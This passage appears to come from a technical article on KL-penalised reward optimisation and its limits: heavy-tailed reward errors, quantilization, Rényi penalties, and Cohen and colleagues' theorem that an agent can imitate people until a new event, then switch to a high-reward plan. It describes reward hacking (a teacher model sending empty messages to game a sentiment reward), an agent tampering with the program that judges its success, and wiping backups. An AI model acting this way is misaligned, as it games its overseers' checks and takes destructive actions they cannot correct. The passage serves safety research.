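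The operator would probably not discover the problem by sampling from the base policy. A set of 20,000 samples has a 2% chance of containing the worthless reply. If the reply is missing, the operator would estimate a multiplier of 1, which raises the share of worthless replies to 1.3%. A correlation between score and quality is not much reassurance either. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with two common outputs and a rare one with a base probability of 0.02. The better of the common outputs scores higher than the other, but the rare output is the worst of the three and scores highest. As β falls, the penalised policy moves nearly all its probability to the rare output.

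The last row of the table describes *quantilization*, which chooses at random among good enough actions instead of taking the best. It is also a minimum cross-entropy update, under the pointwise constraint that every score is in the top 10%. Since conditioning can make a reply at most ten times as likely, the worthless reply stays rare. The tilted policy with the same average score is closer to the base policy, but produces the worthless reply about 6,000 times as often. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls quantilization appealing in some ways but objects that it needs a trusted starting distribution. It also warns that narrowing the top group may seem to improve performance until the method suddenly fails.

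*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about rewards that contain little information about what people want. A sufficiently capable agent that simply maximised such a reward would cause a catastrophe, but the paper proves that some reward of this kind can still improve on present performance if a KL term limits the optimisation enough.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

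*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the measured reward as the sum of a reply's true quality and an error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If the measured reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average reward while their relative entropy to the base policy is arbitrarily close to zero, as in the earlier example of an agent's checks. When the heavy tail comes from the error and true quality is light-tailed, the true quality of these policies' replies is hardly better than the base policy's.

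If the error and the quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the penalised optimum instead grows without bound as β falls. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds a similar divide. Normally distributed errors do little harm, but if the errors have a power-law tail thicker than that of the true goal, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest-scoring options.

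Kwa and colleagues find the same contrast when they condition on a reward above a threshold, which is a pointwise constraint. As the threshold rises, average quality returns to that of the base policy if the errors are sufficiently heavy-tailed, but grows without limit if they are very light-tailed and independent of quality. Without independence, even light-tailed errors can stop this growth. In one of their examples, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward has errors only on replies with quality between −1 and 1. High rewards then come mostly from errors on mediocre replies. Kwa and colleagues give the limiting average quality as 0, but it should be 1, because replies near the top of that range need the smallest error to pass the threshold. With either limit, raising the threshold eventually stops helping.

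Experiments tested whether two real reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling with 7 billion, have heavy-tailed rewards. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The results were consistent with light tails, although Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The best text found in a search for unusually high rewards scored about 2.6 points above the chat model's average, but the chat model would write it with a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that used that text in 1% of replies would diverge from the chat model by 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only 0.026.

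This is reassuring about those two models, but the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and light-tailed rewards only suggest light-tailed errors. Even light-tailed errors can do harm if they depend on true quality. Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that too much optimisation against a reward model lowers true quality, and Kwa and colleagues think this dependence is the reason. They conclude that the KL term alone cannot explain RLHF's success so far.

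A bounded reward avoids the infinite case, and a yes-or-no feature is already bounded. But a bound does not remove mistakes in the reward. In the table above, no reply scores more than 10, and the policy still favors the worthless reply when β is small. Cutting off extreme values can also distort the goal, for example by leading a trading agent to ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one.

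### Other limits on change

Later work has tried replacing relative entropy with measures that respond more strongly to large increases in probability. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use the Rényi divergence of order α > 1. They prove that limiting this divergence also limits the gain in average reward, even for many heavy-tailed rewards. The guarantee assumes that the tails fall faster than any power law, so it does not cover rewards with power-law tails.

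One experiment compared KL and higher-order Rényi penalties by training a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on a small reward model and scoring the results with a stronger one. Open reward models often look light-tailed, so the researchers created heavy tails by raising the rewards to the power of 6, 8 or 10. With a KL penalty, scores from the stronger reward model rose and then collapsed while the training reward kept increasing. Higher-order Rényi penalties gave steadier results. The experiment shows how the penalties behave when rewards have heavy tails, but not how often rewards have them, and the final scores also came from a reward model. In a comparison across five environments, *Correlated Proxies* (2024) likewise found that a chi-squared penalty, closely related to the Rényi divergence of order 2, often prevented exploitation of flawed rewards better than a KL penalty.

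The strictest option is to limit the largest ratio q(x)/p(x) over all outputs. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) uses such a limit to keep a model close to one trained without a copyrighted work, so that no event's probability can rise by more than a fixed factor.

For each measure, the next table uses the smallest limit that still lets the file agent ask half the time. It shows how high a policy within that limit could raise the probability of an event whose base probability is one in a million.

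| Measure | Smallest limit | Highest probability of the event |
|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy, KL(q‖p) | 0.51 nats | 5.2% |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | 1.02 nats | 0.13% |
| Logarithm of the largest ratio q(x)/p(x) | 1.61 nats | 0.0005% |

The exact update is the same under all three measures, so the choice of measure matters only for policies that differ from that update. Even the strictest limit does not rule out every harm. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy the copyright version of this limit and still enable users to copy a work word for word.

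Two other methods adjust the selection of replies instead of the training penalty. For each prompt, *Best-of-Tails* (2026) draws several replies, estimates the shape of the reward's upper tail, and adjusts how strongly it favours the highest scores. *Whether or Where?* (2026) studies whether a reply's rank by score still predicts its true quality near the top of a fixed set of candidates.

### Mistakes in the base policy

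All these limits restrict how far the new policy can move from the base policy, which is useful only if the base policy can be trusted. A language model usually begins as an imitation of human writing. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to an imitator does not guarantee staying close to the people it imitates.

Suppose a trusted administrator never wipes backups, but the imitator wipes them with probability 1%. The relative entropy from the administrator to the imitator is only 0.01 nats, so the imitation looks excellent. A new policy identical to the imitator has zero relative entropy to the imitator but infinite relative entropy to the administrator, because it sometimes wipes backups, which the administrator never does.

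An ideal imitator has to make some errors of this kind. In a situation unlike any in its training data, it cannot know what the trusted person would do, so it must give some probability to acts that the person would in fact never take. Cohen and colleagues study an imitator based on Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of Bayesian prediction that considers every computer program and favours short ones. Their main theorem shows how a reward-seeking agent could exploit its uncertainty:

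1. The imitator treats each program as a hypothesis about how the trusted person acts. A program of n bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, which then changes according to how well the program predicts the person's actions.
2. For every such program there is another that behaves identically until some new event happens, then switches to a policy with nearly the highest possible reward. If the extra instructions take Δ bits, the second program starts with about 2^−Δ times the weight of the first.
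3. Until the event happens, the two programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data can favour one over the other.
4. Adding up all the programs that switch, the imitator gives the high-reward policy a weight of at least about 2^−Δ when the event happens. An agent that follows this policy from then on has a relative entropy to the imitator of at most about 0.69Δ nats.

The extra instructions need to describe only the event, the reward, a target level of reward and a procedure that searches for a plan, so they can be short even if the plan is long and complicated. If they take 100 bits, switching adds about 69 nats of divergence, or 0.00007 nats per token over a lifetime of a million tokens. The agent can imitate people until the event happens, which leaves all of the permitted divergence for afterwards.

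More training data helps very little, because simple new events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of the shortest description of an event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their KL limit holds whatever the agent observes, so the result does not depend on a large change in rare situations being hidden by an average.

The theorem shows that a high-reward policy exists at a small KL divergence from the original policy, but not that training will find it. Such a policy is dangerous only if the highest rewards come from harmful behaviour, the agent is capable enough to discover that behaviour, and the lifetime KL limit is loose enough to permit it. Solomonoff induction is also impossible to compute, and real language models only resemble it.

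To test part of the argument, Cohen and colleagues trained the language model Mixtral to play a teacher talking to a student, played by the original model. The teacher earned a reward when a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies as positive. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, with a total KL limit of 10 or 20 nats.

With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies too, which the classifier rated as neutral, and this earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, because once the silence had begun, the original model also gave continued silence a high probability. With 10 nats, the teacher used the same strategy less successfully. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the original model's teaching better than the 10-nat agent's in 85% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat agent's in 89%. In conversations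 twice as long with the same total limit, empty replies were about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, although the divergence per token had halved.

The experiment supports the claim that training can turn an imitator towards simple behaviour that people would rarely show, with only a small divergence from the imitator's original policy. For repeated silence to be within 10 nats of human behaviour, teachers would have to have repeatedly said nothing in at least one in 22,000 of the original training conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that they did so that often. But silence is simple, so the experiment did not test whether a small divergence also allows complicated high-reward plans.

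### An imitator that asks for help

As an alternative, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator. It keeps the most plausible hypotheses about the trusted person and gives each act the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability. The table gives an example with three hypotheses.

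| | Asks first | Deletes the files | Wipes the backups | Asks for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | – |
| Hypothesis B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | – |
| Hypothesis C | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 |

If the pessimistic imitator keeps the true description of the person among its hypotheses, it never assigns an act a higher probability than the person does. Any policy within a given KL limit of the imitator is therefore also within that limit of the person, so if the person would never wipe the backups, the policy can't either. The agent asks for help less often over time, but it may always need some human oversight.

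Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest using several models in place of the hypotheses, but hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models might miss the same danger. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) gives a practical method of this kind, which draws an output from one of several models at random and is more likely to accept it if even the models that give it the lowest probabilities give it a fair one. After a set number of rejections, the method gives no answer. Ebtekar and Cohen's *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) instead makes the agent believe that a large negative reward is possible, so it avoids untried schemes once it has consistently earned high rewards.

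### Fixed targets with an imperfect base

The theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies to any target value below the maximum, not only to agents that maximise reward, so an operator who requires a very high average reward could face the same problem. Whether the problem arises depends on how the imitator would normally reach the target.

Suppose an operator requires an agent to complete a difficult task, and a program judges success. The imitator completes the task honestly in 10% of attempts and tampers with the program in one attempt in a million. Conditioning on success multiplies both probabilities by about 10, so tampering remains rare. But if the imitator completes the task honestly only once in 100 million attempts, 99% of its successes come from tampering, and the updated policy tampers 99% of the time. The exact update can therefore fail without any reward-seeking, because the operator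 asked for something the imitator almost never does honestly.

A modest constraint is much safer, such as requiring the policy to ask first in 50% of cases when the base policy already does so in 10%. The exact update carries over the base policy's mistakes but makes none of them more than five times as likely. A trained network may exceed that limit, because it may meet the constraint with whatever behaviour training finds. Counting compliant replies would not show whether they contain such mistakes, so the operator also has to read a sample of them.
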